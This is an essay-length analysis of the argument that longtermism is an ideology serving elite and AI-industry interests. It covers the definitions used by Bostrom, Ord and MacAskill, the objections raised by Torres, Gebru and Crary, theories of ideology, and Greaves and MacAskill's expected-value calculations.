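# The critique of longtermism as an ideology that serves elite interests

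## What longtermism says, and who objects to it

Longtermism is the ethical view that improving the long-term future is one of the main moral priorities today. A small group of philosophers, most of them at Oxford, developed it in the first two decades of this century. It spread through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how time and money can do the most good. Longtermism concerns a much longer period than ordinary appeals to plan ahead, such as those about climate change, which cover a few decades or perhaps a century. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection by supporters and critics, describe a view on which the right thing to do now may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away. Adherents often conclude that preventing human extinction should come before most other causes.

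Since about 2019, a number of critics have attacked longtermism as a harmful ideology, not just a mistake in moral philosophy. They say it ranks some lives above others, descends from eugenics, leaves unjust institutions unchallenged and gives rich technologists a moral justification for doing as they please. Defenders of work on extinction risk dispute these claims. The two sides disagree partly because "longtermism" covers several positions, some much stronger than others.

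### Effective altruism and expected value

According to New Humanist, a British magazine, Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded what is now the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2009. Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had pledged to give away £1 million of his future earnings, and MacAskill was a student who offered to help. The movement initially favoured charities that hand out mosquito nets in malarial parts of Africa, because nets are cheap and researchers can estimate how many deaths they prevent. Some followers took highly paid jobs so they could donate more, which they called earning to give. The best known of them, Sam Bankman-Fried, later went to prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

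Effective altruists compare causes by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A project with a 1 in 10 chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 100 lives (1,000 × 0.1), so it ranks above a project that is certain to save 50. The method sets no minimum probability, so an unlikely outcome can dominate the sum if it is large enough. Much of the argument about longtermism is about this feature.

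### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject its central term, "existential risk". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they threaten (personal, local or global) and how severe they are (endurable or terminal). A car theft is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Bostrom reserved "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal, in which the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

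The second half of that definition covers more than extinction. A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify, since humanity would survive with its prospects ruined. Ord later shortened the definition. His book, as quoted in the forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity*, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He added that he did not mean "humanity" to exclude other animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*.

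Whether an outcome counts as an existential disaster depends on what "potential" means. One of the four classes of existential disaster in Bostrom's 2002 paper is the "crunch", in which human life continues but humankind never develops into "posthumanity". Under this classification, people could live on for millions of years and the outcome would still be an existential disaster. Ord's definition has no such clause. Some critics describe existential risk as a transhumanist idea, one that makes the technological transformation of human beings part of the goal. That description fits the 2002 paper well, but it fits some later work less well.

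### From a thought experiment to a movement

The idea that extinction is uniquely bad predates longtermism. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage retold in an essay in The New York Review of Books, the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see a larger moral difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was larger, because the death of the last 1 percent would also eliminate humanity's entire future.

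In 2003 Bostrom argued that if total utilitarianism is right, and people should aim at the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, then they should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. In his 2013 doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Nick Beckstead tried to reach a similar conclusion from broader premises. He argued that if humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. He also argued that some actions open to people now could be expected to shift the course of that future by more than a ridiculously small amount. If both claims are true, what matters most, from a global perspective, is to do what is best for the general path that our descendants follow. By "matters" Beckstead meant good and bad consequences for the world in general,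 and he set other moral considerations aside, a limit that his critics do not always mention.

The view had no name until MacAskill proposed "longtermism" in October 2017. People had spoken of those "interested in x-risk reduction". In *'Longtermism'*, MacAskill (2019) called that phrase cumbersome, needlessly negative and inaccurate, since a person might want to prevent extinction purely for the sake of those alive today. By 2017, several of the leading effective altruists, who had begun by measuring deaths from malaria, were writing about the next million years. MacAskill later recalled that the idea had not appealed to him at first. Ord's book *The Precipice* came out in 2020 and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* in 2022. The Centre for Effective Altruism maintains that the two philosophies are best seen as separate, and many effective altruists are not longtermists, but the two movements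 share their founders and several of their largest donors.

### "A" priority or "the" priority

MacAskill's demanding 2017 definition of longtermism made effects on the very long-run future the most important determinant of the value of what people do today. Two years later, in *'Longtermism'*, he distinguished three versions. Longtermism was a particular concern with making the long run go well, strong longtermism was the view that long-run outcomes should concern us most, and "very strong" longtermism was the view that they are overwhelmingly important. In a November 2021 note, he settled on a shorter contrast, in which longtermism is the view that the long-term future is *a* key moral priority of our time and strong longtermism is the view that it is *the* key moral priority.

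MacAskill's reasons were partly about reception. He guessed that most people would find the weaker claim attractive and that the stronger one would meet a lot of resistance. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a review in The New Republic, therefore accused him of playing down the strong view for marketing reasons and offering the mild one as a gateway drug. His 2019 post supports the first charge better than the second. He did consider how the public would respond, but he also wrote that longtermists would get most of what they wanted if people adopted the weaker view and stopped there. He compared that view with environmentalism and feminism, neither of which claims that its cause always comes first.

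The popular books make only the weaker claim. Ord wrote that longtermism is "especially concerned about the impacts of our actions on the longterm future", which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel quotes in *Against Longtermism* (2022) before rejecting the view. In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill argues from three premises: future people count, there could be very many of them, and people today can make their lives go better.

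*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) is the standard academic paper on the strong version. It makes two claims about the most important decisions people face today, namely how a society or a donor should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career a person should choose. The first claim is that every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. The second is that every such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The "far future" means everything after some surprisingly distant date, say 100 years from now. If the first claim is true, a decision-maker can start by considering only far-future effects to find the best options.

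Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, and MacAskill present these as claims about what is best, and they argue separately for a companion thesis about what people ought to do. They also insist that the claims are comparative. Their benchmark for near-term good is mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000. They do not call that benefit small, but they argue that the best spending on the far future does many times more good. By their own account, the argument can hardly do without the premise that a given amount of wellbeing counts the same whenever it occurs. It would fail if wellbeing counted for even modestly less simply because it came later.

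### Two views about people who might never exist

Whether extinction is a loss to anyone beyond the people it kills depends on population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares worlds with different numbers of people. On the total view, a population is better the greater its sum of wellbeing, so adding happy people is an improvement. Extinction would therefore be worse because it prevents all the happy lives that would have followed, and those may vastly outnumber the lives of people now living. The usual objection is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. In his formulation, as quoted by PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, there is some much larger population that would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. For example, two trillion people with one unit of wellbeing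 each have twice the total wellbeing of ten billion people with 100 units each.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The sudden end of humanity would be dreadful for everyone it killed, but it would not be worse for people who never came to exist, because there are no such people. Many people who have never heard of the theory share the intuition behind it. In *What does the future ask of us?*, Mogensen describes a widely held version, on which there is no moral reason to create happy people but there are strong reasons not to create people whose lives would not be worth living. Beckstead devoted a chapter of his dissertation to arguing against such views.

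Greaves and MacAskill concede that the far-future case for preventing extinction may depend on controversial population ethics, so they turn to a different example. A large population might exist in the future whether or not a superintelligent AI system took lasting control of the world, and the question would be how well its members lived. On nearly every theory, better lives would be preferable. The exceptions are "narrow" person-affecting views, on which two futures containing different individuals cannot be compared, and Greaves and MacAskill dismiss these as implausible. A reader who rejects the total view therefore rejects one major argument for longtermism, but would need a further argument to reject the rest.

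### The critics

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, has described spending many years in the longtermist movement, some of them before it had that name. In January 2015, Torres criticized Bostrom's definitions on technical grounds in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Torres was also a visiting scholar for some months at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Torres began criticizing longtermism itself around 2019, and reached a much larger public with two essays in 2021, one in Aeon and the other, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, in Current Affairs. The Current Affairs essay called longtermism "an immensely dangerous ideology" and compared it to a secular religion, arguing that it is popular with the wealthy because its message is one they want to hear.

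Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist known for research on bias in algorithms and a co-founder of the group Black in AI. She left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). At a public event in 2023, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she described how she first encountered effective altruism. Someone had explained the movement to her more than ten years earlier, and she was put off by the talk of using data to give money away efficiently, which seemed to replace ties with the people around you with something abstract. Then an acquaintance came back from an effective altruism conference where the investor Peter Thiel had given the keynote speech, and told her that even a minute chance of a hostile superintelligence outweighed everything else,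 because so many people might live in the future. Gebru thought this was ridiculous, but at the time she could ignore it. By 2023 she no longer could, she said, because people with these beliefs were funding and building the most widely used AI systems and getting in the way of her own work. In 2024 she and Torres published a paper that groups longtermism with effective altruism, transhumanism and four other movements under the acronym TESCREAL.

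Alice Crary, a moral philosopher at the New School in New York, first criticised effective altruism and then extended her criticism to longtermism. She is concerned with institutions, and the New Republic's reviewer quotes her description of effective altruism as a philosophy for "perpetuating the institutions that reliably produce the ills they address". Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked in existential-risk research themselves, Cremer at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Cambridge centre. In a paper at the end of 2021, they objected to how a small, like-minded group had come to define the field and its values. They wanted the study of human extinction to continue, but more democratically.

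These critics hold different positions. Gebru objects mainly to the AI industry, and Crary to a style of moral thinking. Cremer and Kemp want to reform a discipline that Torres came to see as spreading a dangerous ideology. Schwitzgebel is one of the philosophers who think longtermism is false but not sinister, and he admits that he finds it appealing.

### Long-term thinking without longtermism

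Torres writes in the Current Affairs essay, "You ought to care equally about people no matter when they exist", and argues that distance in time is no better an excuse for neglect than distance in space. Because climate change will harm people hundreds or thousands of years from now, Torres thinks the living should make sacrifices to prevent it. Torres's motto is to care about the long term but not to be a longtermist. Torres rejects a duty to fulfil humanity's "potential", which the essay describes as subjugating nature, maximising economic output, replacing humanity with a posthuman species, colonising the universe and filling it with simulated minds.

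In 2019 MacAskill defined longtermism minimally as the view that people in the future matter as much as people now, that society currently favours the present, and that we should correct this. Torres accepts the first claim outright and comes close to accepting the other two, and so would count as a longtermist by this definition. The disagreement starts with people who might never exist. Torres wants to protect whoever will be alive in a thousand years but sees no comparable duty to bring more people into being, whereas those who hold the total view would consider the absence of those extra people an enormous loss. The two sides also disagree about whether a good future has to be posthuman, a question on which longtermists themselves are divided.

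Longtermists disagree about much else. 80,000 Hours' *Longtermism*, an introduction from a charity that gives careers advice to effective altruists, rejects the claim that only future generations matter and accepts that the whole argument may be flawed. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, distinguish a version that covers a few risks and a few kinds of decision from one that would affect much more of what people do with their resources. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, has since shifted some of his attention away from extinction, arguing that humanity could survive and still end up with a far worse future than it might have had.

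## What it means to call longtermism an ideology

Torres calls longtermism a dangerous ideology, and Crary calls it a toxic one. Gebru and Torres count it among seven related ideologies behind the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. The word "ideology" can be a neutral description or a serious accusation. The accusation is harder to prove than it looks, because it concerns why people hold a belief as well as whether it is true.

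### Two senses of the word

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ideology* (2025), the French philosopher Antoine Destutt de Tracy is usually credited with coining the word, which he used around 1800 for a science of ideas. He hoped this science would teach people to notice when their desires were leading them into error. Napoleon attacked Destutt de Tracy and his colleagues for trying to replace tradition with rational systems, and over time "ideology" came to mean the ideas themselves, often bad ones.

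In the neutral sense, an ideology is any worldview or political outlook. Liberalism, socialism, environmentalism and longtermism are all ideologies in this sense, and the label carries no criticism. In the critical sense, an ideology is a set of beliefs that is distorted and helps keep unjust social arrangements in place. Critics of longtermism usually mean the critical sense, but they disagree about which fault matters most.

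In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the political philosopher Raymond Geuss sorted the faults that can make a belief ideological into those of content, social function and origin. The belief that women are naturally unfit to govern can have all three. Its content is false, it helps keep men in power where people accept it, and its origin is tainted if men came to believe it because it suited them and then taught it to everyone else. These faults can occur separately. A true belief may help to maintain an unjust government, and a person may arrive at a true belief from a discreditable motive. Buchanan and Levinson (2025) point out in *Theories of Ideology* that some critics of ideology rely on one kind of fault and others on all of them.

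Tommie Shelby, a Harvard philosopher who writes about racism, holds that an ideology is faulty in both content and function. In the definition that Haslanger quotes, an ideology consists of "widely held", loosely connected beliefs and judgements that misrepresent important facts about society. For Shelby, these beliefs must also help to establish or reinforce oppression. A true belief that happens to help the rich would not count as ideological, and neither would a false belief that harms nobody. To apply Shelby's definition to longtermism, a critic would have to show that longtermists misdescribe the world and that their misdescription helps sustain an injustice.

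The words "widely held" cause another difficulty. Theories of ideology are mostly attempts to explain why oppressed people put up with their condition. Most people have never heard of longtermism, so it cannot be stopping them from rebelling. Its adherents are mainly students, academics, AI researchers and some very rich donors, so if it is an ideology, it is one for elites and the people who advise them.

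In one respect this makes the critics' task easier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little evidence that oppressed groups generally believe in their own inferiority. The usual evidence is that they do not revolt, which is what the theory is supposed to explain. There is better evidence that powerful people come to believe false things about their own virtue and popularity, because people who depend on their favour flatter them.

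### How Torres, Gebru and Crary use it

Torres's essay in Current Affairs uses "ideology" in two senses. The philosopher McGrath distinguishes a Marxist sense, in which ideologies are rationalisations that serve somebody's interests, from a sense in which they are a pseudoscientific and totalitarian form of zealotry. Torres makes the charge of rationalisation by writing that rich people like longtermism because "it tells them exactly what they want to hear". Torres also makes the charge of zealotry, describing a "sacred dogma" whose followers might use extraordinary means against anyone who stood in their way. The two charges fit different people, because someone who rationalises bends a doctrine to suit his interests, while a zealot sacrifices his interests to the doctrine. Some donors may be rationalising and some researchers may be zealots, but evidence about the donors would not show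 anything about the researchers.

Gebru uses "ideology" in a sense closer to the neutral one. In their 2024 paper, she and Torres use the seven movements to explain why so many people in the AI industry treat AGI as an obvious goal. They also trace the movements' ideas back to twentieth-century eugenics, which in Geuss's terms is a criticism of longtermism's origin.

Crary (2023) develops the critical sense of "ideology" most fully. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, she argues that the movement owes its success to its "compatibility with the very socioeconomic arrangements" that produced the dangers it is meant to prevent, and not to the quality of its moral thinking. She accepts that many longtermists are sincere. In a footnote, she praises the philosopher Kieran Setiya's critique of MacAskill but complains that Setiya treated the theory as "a mere set of ideas" when it is "a materially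 significant ideology". For Crary, then, a critic who refutes longtermism must still explain how a bad theory attracted so much money and influence. She writes that her argument applies to both weak and strong longtermism.

Crary (2026) makes a stronger claim three years later in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, a talk given in April of that year. She calls longtermism the "main ideological instrument" with which AI companies present the building of AGI as philanthropy. Ideas can be compatible with an economic system by accident, but calling them an instrument implies that someone uses them. Unlike the 2023 claim, the 2026 claim therefore needs evidence of how companies and their leaders use longtermist ideas.

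### The critique as an argument

No single critic asserts everything in the argument below, and some of them would reject parts of it. Taken together, however, their writings support a case that goes roughly like this:

1. Longtermists rank some lives above others: future lives above present ones, and lives in rich countries above lives in poor ones.
2. Longtermism descends from eugenics.
3. Longtermists leave unjust institutions unexamined.
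4. Rich patrons sustain longtermism.
5. Longtermism diverts concern from present harms, moves decisions to a few people and benefits AI companies.
6. Therefore, people accept longtermism because it is useful to elites, and not because it is true.

The critique's conclusion is a claim about causes, but most of its premises are not. Longtermists might rank lives unfairly and ignore institutions because they reasoned badly, not because doing so served anyone's interests. If longtermism descends from eugenics, that would show where some of its ideas came from, but not why a student finds them convincing today. The claims that rich patrons pay for longtermism and that elites benefit from it bear most directly on the conclusion, but they don't establish it either. A smoke alarm manufacturer profits from the belief that house fires kill people and may pay for advertisements that spread it, but people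 still have good reason to believe it.

To close the gap, a critic needs the further premise that longtermism would have far fewer adherents if it were less useful to the rich. There is evidence on both sides. Parfit compared his two nuclear wars at the end of a long philosophy book in 1984, long before technology billionaires became interested, so their patronage cannot explain where the idea came from. It might explain how the idea later acquired institutes, fellowships and a publicity campaign. On the other hand, Torres spent years in the movement before turning against it, and Schwitzgebel finds the view appealing even though he thinks it is false. The arguments evidently attract some people for reasons other than self-interest.

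### The genetic fallacy and debunking arguments

A longtermist could reply that the whole critique commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a belief because of where it came from. Aytac and Rossi's *Ideology Critique without Morality* (2022) describes the fallacy as confusing a flaw in a belief's history with a lack of arguments for it. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure despite its origin because they have tested it.

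Yet the history of a belief sometimes weakens it. Suppose a man discovers that he supports absolute monarchy only because his teachers drilled it into him as a child. Absolute monarchy might still be the best form of government, and Thomas Hobbes argued for it in *Leviathan*. But the man has never weighed Hobbes's arguments, so once he learns why he holds his belief, he has no good reason to be confident in it. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It works when a person believes something only because of certain social facts, those facts are not reasons to think it true, and learning about them would undermine the belief. It removes the person's justification but leaves open whether the belief is true.

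Aytac and Rossi, who use the monarchy example themselves, apply the idea to political power. Their simplest case is a patriarchal society in which everyone believes that fathers have the whole family's interests at heart, because fathers have taught them so. The belief is suspect because fathers are judging their own case, like scholars refereeing their own manuscripts. Psychologists have found that groups of all kinds tend to believe whatever suits their position, but a powerful group can also spread its belief widely and protect it from challenge. Weaker groups then adopt the belief, which helps the powerful group stay in power. According to Aytac and Rossi, we should debunk a belief if and only if hierarchical power explains why it is common across society and the belief's persistence helps preserve the social order that relies on that power. They add that, in practice, the evidence for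 both conditions will be a matter of degree.

Longtermism fits this model only partly. It is not widely held, and its basic premises, such as that future people count and that there could be very many of them, are not claims about who should be in charge. Aytac and Rossi make a similar distinction using the example of a mathematics teacher, whose belief that pupils ought to obey her may be self-serving but whose belief in Pythagoras's theorem need not be.

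The model fits much better when the belief itself justifies the believer's position. In her 2026 talk, Crary quotes Elon Musk as saying of his own businesses, "They are philanthropy." A billionaire who concludes that his own companies are doing humanity's most important work has a personal stake in that conclusion. A debunking argument is therefore a serious threat to the claim that certain companies ought to build AGI, but a much weaker one to the claim that human extinction would be a terrible loss.

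Torres offers some evidence that longtermists protect their views from challenge. Three colleagues withdrew from joint projects after Torres published a short critique, and Torres says that longtermists had pressured them. Simon Jenkins, another early effective altruist, recalled that someone at the Centre for Effective Altruism phoned him within an hour after he posted a criticism on Facebook and told him not to question the movement. If such pressure were common, outsiders would have less reason to trust any agreement among longtermists. But these are individual testimonies, and there is also evidence of openness. For example, Greaves and her fellow editors included critics alongside supporters in their volume of essays.

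The critics are open to debunking as well. Buchanan and Levinson ask how theorists who live in a society can know that its ideologies have not distorted their own judgement. Crary ends her talk with a plea to protect the humanities and social sciences from cuts, and a hostile reader could object that, as a professor of philosophy, she has a professional interest in making it. That objection would not refute her, just as Musk's description of MacAskill's book as "a close match for my philosophy" does not refute MacAskill.

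Aytac and Rossi try to reduce this problem by basing the critique on social science rather than moral judgements, since moral convictions may themselves be products of power. Sleat (2025), in *Against realist ideology critique*, answers that political theory cannot do without morality. The main critics of longtermism do rely on moral judgements. Crary calls its treatment of climate change callous and finds a racist strain in it, so her argument will persuade only readers who share those judgements or whom she can convince of them.

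### Why benefit alone explains nothing

Another objection concerns the idea that ideology has a social function. *Ideology and Self-Emancipation* (Roberts 2024) sets out the traditional account, in which ideology exists because it benefits the ruling class, mainly by making domination look legitimate or natural. This account explains ideology by its effects, but effects come after their causes. Biologists can say that animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, but only because natural selection connects the effect to the cause. Animals with better hearts left more offspring.

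The social theorist Jon Elster and the philosopher Michael Rosen, who wrote *On Voluntary Servitude* (1996), objected that theorists of ideology often claim an idea serves a function without showing how that function explains the idea's existence. Elster preferred to read Marx as explaining ideology through the behaviour of individuals, without appeal to functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who claims that an idea exists because of its social function has to identify a process through which useful ideas arise and spread while useless ones die out. This process may be deliberate or unintended.

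The same requirement applies to longtermism. Almost any prominent doctrine will benefit someone powerful, so the fact that AI companies gain from longtermism does not by itself explain why anyone believes it. Critics can offer two mechanisms in reply.

One is selective funding. Twenty young philosophers might sincerely hold twenty different views about what matters most, and rich donors might pay for research on the few they find agreeable. The philosophers who hold those views get posts, hire assistants, write popular books and teach students, while many of the others leave for other work. After some years the agreeable views dominate, though nobody has lied or changed their mind. Crary seems to have something like this in mind when she says that money gives damaging ideas "a foothold with the public". Selective funding would also explain how she can grant that longtermists are sincere and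 still deny that their success reflects the merit of their ideas.

This is a plausible mechanism of the kind Elster and Rosen asked for, but a critic who uses it has to show that donors chose longtermism because it suited them. If the arguments persuaded them, their money would still have amplified the view, but the arguments would be part of the explanation. It would help to know whether equally well-argued views with conclusions that donors liked less failed to attract money, and whether researchers' conclusions changed when their funding changed.

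The other mechanism is wishful thinking by the powerful, which would explain why donors prefer some views to others. A technology investor who becomes a longtermist learns that global poverty may come second and that the most important problem lies in his own industry. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* adds that he can then regard his fortune as a qualification for saving the world, without asking what injustices helped to produce it. People who depend on him have little reason to disagree. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, observed that slaveholders never learned to reason well because nobody around them could speak frankly. An institute that depends on a billionaire's grants faces a far milder form of the same constraint on speaking frankly.

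Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that venture capitalists can present extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty by claiming to reduce existential risk. These investors back young companies that will probably fail but might grow enormously. The paper's evidence is public statements and documents, which can show how investors justify their conduct but not whether they would have invested less without that justification.

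Wishful thinking does not explain the less welcome conclusions well. People who share the longtermists' fear of extinction tell AI companies that their products might kill everyone. Crary herself mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who wants the United States to halt AI research and, if necessary, destroy rogue data centres from the air, which few investors in AI want to hear. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analysed 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, and found a wide range of attitudes to technology. Pérez-Urbina also notes that longtermism can lead people either to criticise new technology or to insist on building AGI.

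Perhaps the powerful accept the flattering conclusions and ignore the rest. That would be good evidence of wishful thinking, but it would also mean that only some longtermist ideas are useful to them. Crary reports that Donald Trump's second term brought a shift from worry about AGI to "accelerationism", enthusiasm for building AI as fast as possible. If AI leaders gave up their worries when the political climate changed, their earlier commitment may have been partly a matter of convenience, as the critics suspect. But it would also mean that the industry can justify itself without longtermism.

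### False, harmful, or believed because it is useful

Critics often make three claims about longtermism without separating them: that it is false, that it is harmful, and that people believe it because it is useful to elites. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* makes all three in one sentence, describing a movement that "uses a bankrupt morality to justify profiting" from the systems that most threaten the future. "Bankrupt" is a judgement on the theory, the threat to the future is the harm, and justifying profit is how the theory is useful to elites. Showing that the moral theory is sound would answer only the first claim.

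Facts about donors cannot settle whether longtermism is false, because that is a philosophical question about population ethics, very small probabilities and how far anyone can predict the effects of their actions.

Whether longtermism is harmful depends on what people have done in its name, compared with what they would otherwise have done. A true doctrine can do harm if people apply it badly or carry it to extremes. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who takes extinction risk seriously, has worried about what political leaders might do if they took Bostrom's calculations to heart. A person can share this worry without thinking the calculations are wrong.

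Whether people believe longtermism because it is useful is a question for historians and psychologists. The answer matters more for some longtermist claims than for others. Anyone can check the steps of Greaves and MacAskill's argument, and a reader who has done so has little reason to care who paid for it. Estimates of risk are harder to check. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from superintelligent machines, and readers cannot derive these numbers from premises they already accept. They have to rely on his judgement and that of the researchers around him, so they have good reason to ask who funds those researchers and what the funders stand to gain.

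## Future people against present people

Critics who accuse longtermists of ranking lives mean, first, that longtermists let the unborn outweigh the living. Torres bases this charge on calculations and quotations from longtermists' own papers, so readers can check it against the originals.

### How one in 100 million becomes a million lives

Greaves and MacAskill start by estimating how many people are still to come. For their most cautious figure, they assume that humanity never leaves Earth, never creates conscious machines and lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species does. Ten billion lives per century for 10,000 centuries makes 10¹⁴ lives, or a hundred trillion. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, because they also give some weight to futures in which people settle other solar systems or conscious minds run on computers. The largest possible future accounts for most of the total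 in a sum like this. Even a 0.01 percent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way would add 10³² lives.

They then multiply the number of future lives by a change in probability. One millionth of one percentage point is one in 100 million, or 10⁻⁸. If some action lowers the near-term risk of extinction by that much, and 10¹⁴ lives depend on humanity's survival, the expected gain is 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶, or a million lives. With 10²⁴ future lives, the expected gain from the same reduction is ten quadrillion lives. Both results assume the total view and that these lives are, on average, well worth living.

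Greaves and MacAskill estimate how many lives $100 would save, in expectation, through three kinds of spending on risk reduction. They compare these estimates with the 0.025 lives that $100 spent on mosquito nets saves in the near future.

| What the $100 pays for | If 10²⁴ lives are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
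| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the cautious estimate, nets do about 800 times as much good as the search for asteroids and slightly more than the work on pandemics. Only AI safety does more good than nets, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports the AI figure. They assume at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, well below the 1 to 10 percent that surveyed experts tend to give, and they estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred. A longtermist therefore has to assume a very large and speculative future in order to rely on asteroids, the best-measured risk, or else accept the modest future and rely on a guess about AI.

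### Torres's two buttons

In the Current Affairs essay, Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. The first saves a million living people. The second very slightly raises the probability that 10¹⁴ people will come to exist in the far future. Torres writes that longtermists would have to flip a coin because the two options have the same expected value, and hopes that the reader would not.

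The case follows from the sentence in the paper if one accepts the total view and ranks options by expected value. Torres leaves out two complications. The second button also saves present people, since extinction would kill everyone now alive, but it saves only 80 of them in expectation (eight billion multiplied by one in 100 million). The million people saved by the first button would also affect the far future, through their descendants and their work. Greaves and MacAskill deliberately ignore such effects when they assess mosquito nets. They allow that nets might be the best thing for the far future, though they doubt it. The buttons may therefore not be exactly equal, but nobody knows which is better.

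Much of the case's force probably comes from the odds. In 99,999,999 out of 100 million cases, a person who presses the second button changes nothing and lets a million people die. Greaves and MacAskill discuss a similar choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, yet they grant that it seems at least permissible to save the thousand. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always requires such gambles when the prize is big enough. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail.

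They tentatively side with the gamble because the alternatives also look bad. Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas describe a chain of gambles that starts with a modest benefit for certain. Each later gamble offers a much larger prize at very slightly worse odds, until the last offers an enormous prize with almost no chance of winning. A person who prefers the first gamble to the last must either refuse some step or hold preferences that run in a circle. Refusing a step means turning down an arbitrarily larger prize to avoid an arbitrarily small drop in the odds.

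Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the real odds are not so extreme. People wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles, when the risk of death is about one in a million, and this isn't considered fanatical. They estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. They concede that a donor with $10,000 might change the odds by only one in ten billion, which is too small for the helmet comparison to support their argument.

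This defence works against the second button as Torres describes it, since one in 100 million is a hundred times smaller than the cyclist's risk. But it gives no priority to living people. If the second button lowered the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, which is large enough to take seriously by Greaves and MacAskill's standard, it would be worth a billion lives in expectation, as much as a first button that saved a billion living people.

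Bostrom's version, as Torres quotes it, is more extreme. Bostrom assumes a 1 percent chance of a future with 10⁵⁴ conscious beings and considers reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He values this reduction at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. Multiplying the figures Torres reports gives 10³², a trillion times more. A discrepancy that large would invalidate an ordinary calculation, but here the conclusion is the same with either figure, which is a reason to distrust the method at this scale.

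### What Bostrom wrote, and what later drafts dropped

Defenders of longtermism have accused Torres of selective quotation. The charge is right about some passages and weak about others.

The phrase "mere ripples" comes from a passage in Bostrom's 2002 paper about why people are badly prepared for existential risks. Bostrom argues that our instincts and customs developed in response to recurring dangers, and his list of these includes wild animals, earthquakes, Chernobyl, smallpox, AIDS and the two world wars. He writes that such events are tragic for the people they strike, but that even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Torres keeps the concession about tragedy, so the quotation is fair. Torres also mentions the Holocaust in brackets when summarising the list, though Bostrom does not name it there.

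In Bostrom's defence, he writes earlier in the paper that calling a disaster "endurable" does not make it acceptable, and that a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years would be extremely horrible. But right after the ripples remark, in a sentence Torres does not quote, he claims that these catastrophes "haven't significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness". The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, so this could be true only in comparison with everyone who has ever lived, and a reader who disliked the ripples remark will not like this claim any better.

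*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes a related criticism of Bostrom's classification of risks, which classes genocide as a "local" risk. His own example is the annihilation of several Native American peoples. Bostrom could answer that "local" describes how many people a disaster affects, not how much it matters. Still, he uses the scheme to set aside the destruction of whole peoples and concentrate on other risks.

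The charge of selective quotation is stronger for the other famous phrase. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) describes a disaster that destroys civilisation but leaves survivors who can rebuild as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres quotes this but omits the next sentence, where Bostrom says that the two kinds of catastrophe differ in quality, but that "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". The omission matters because Torres uses the line to show that Bostrom thinks little of such a massacre. Torres's Aeon essay, *Against Longtermism* (the same title as Schwitzgebel's), adds that past atrocities become "almost imperceptible trivialities" from this perspective, which is Torres's wording and not Bostrom's.

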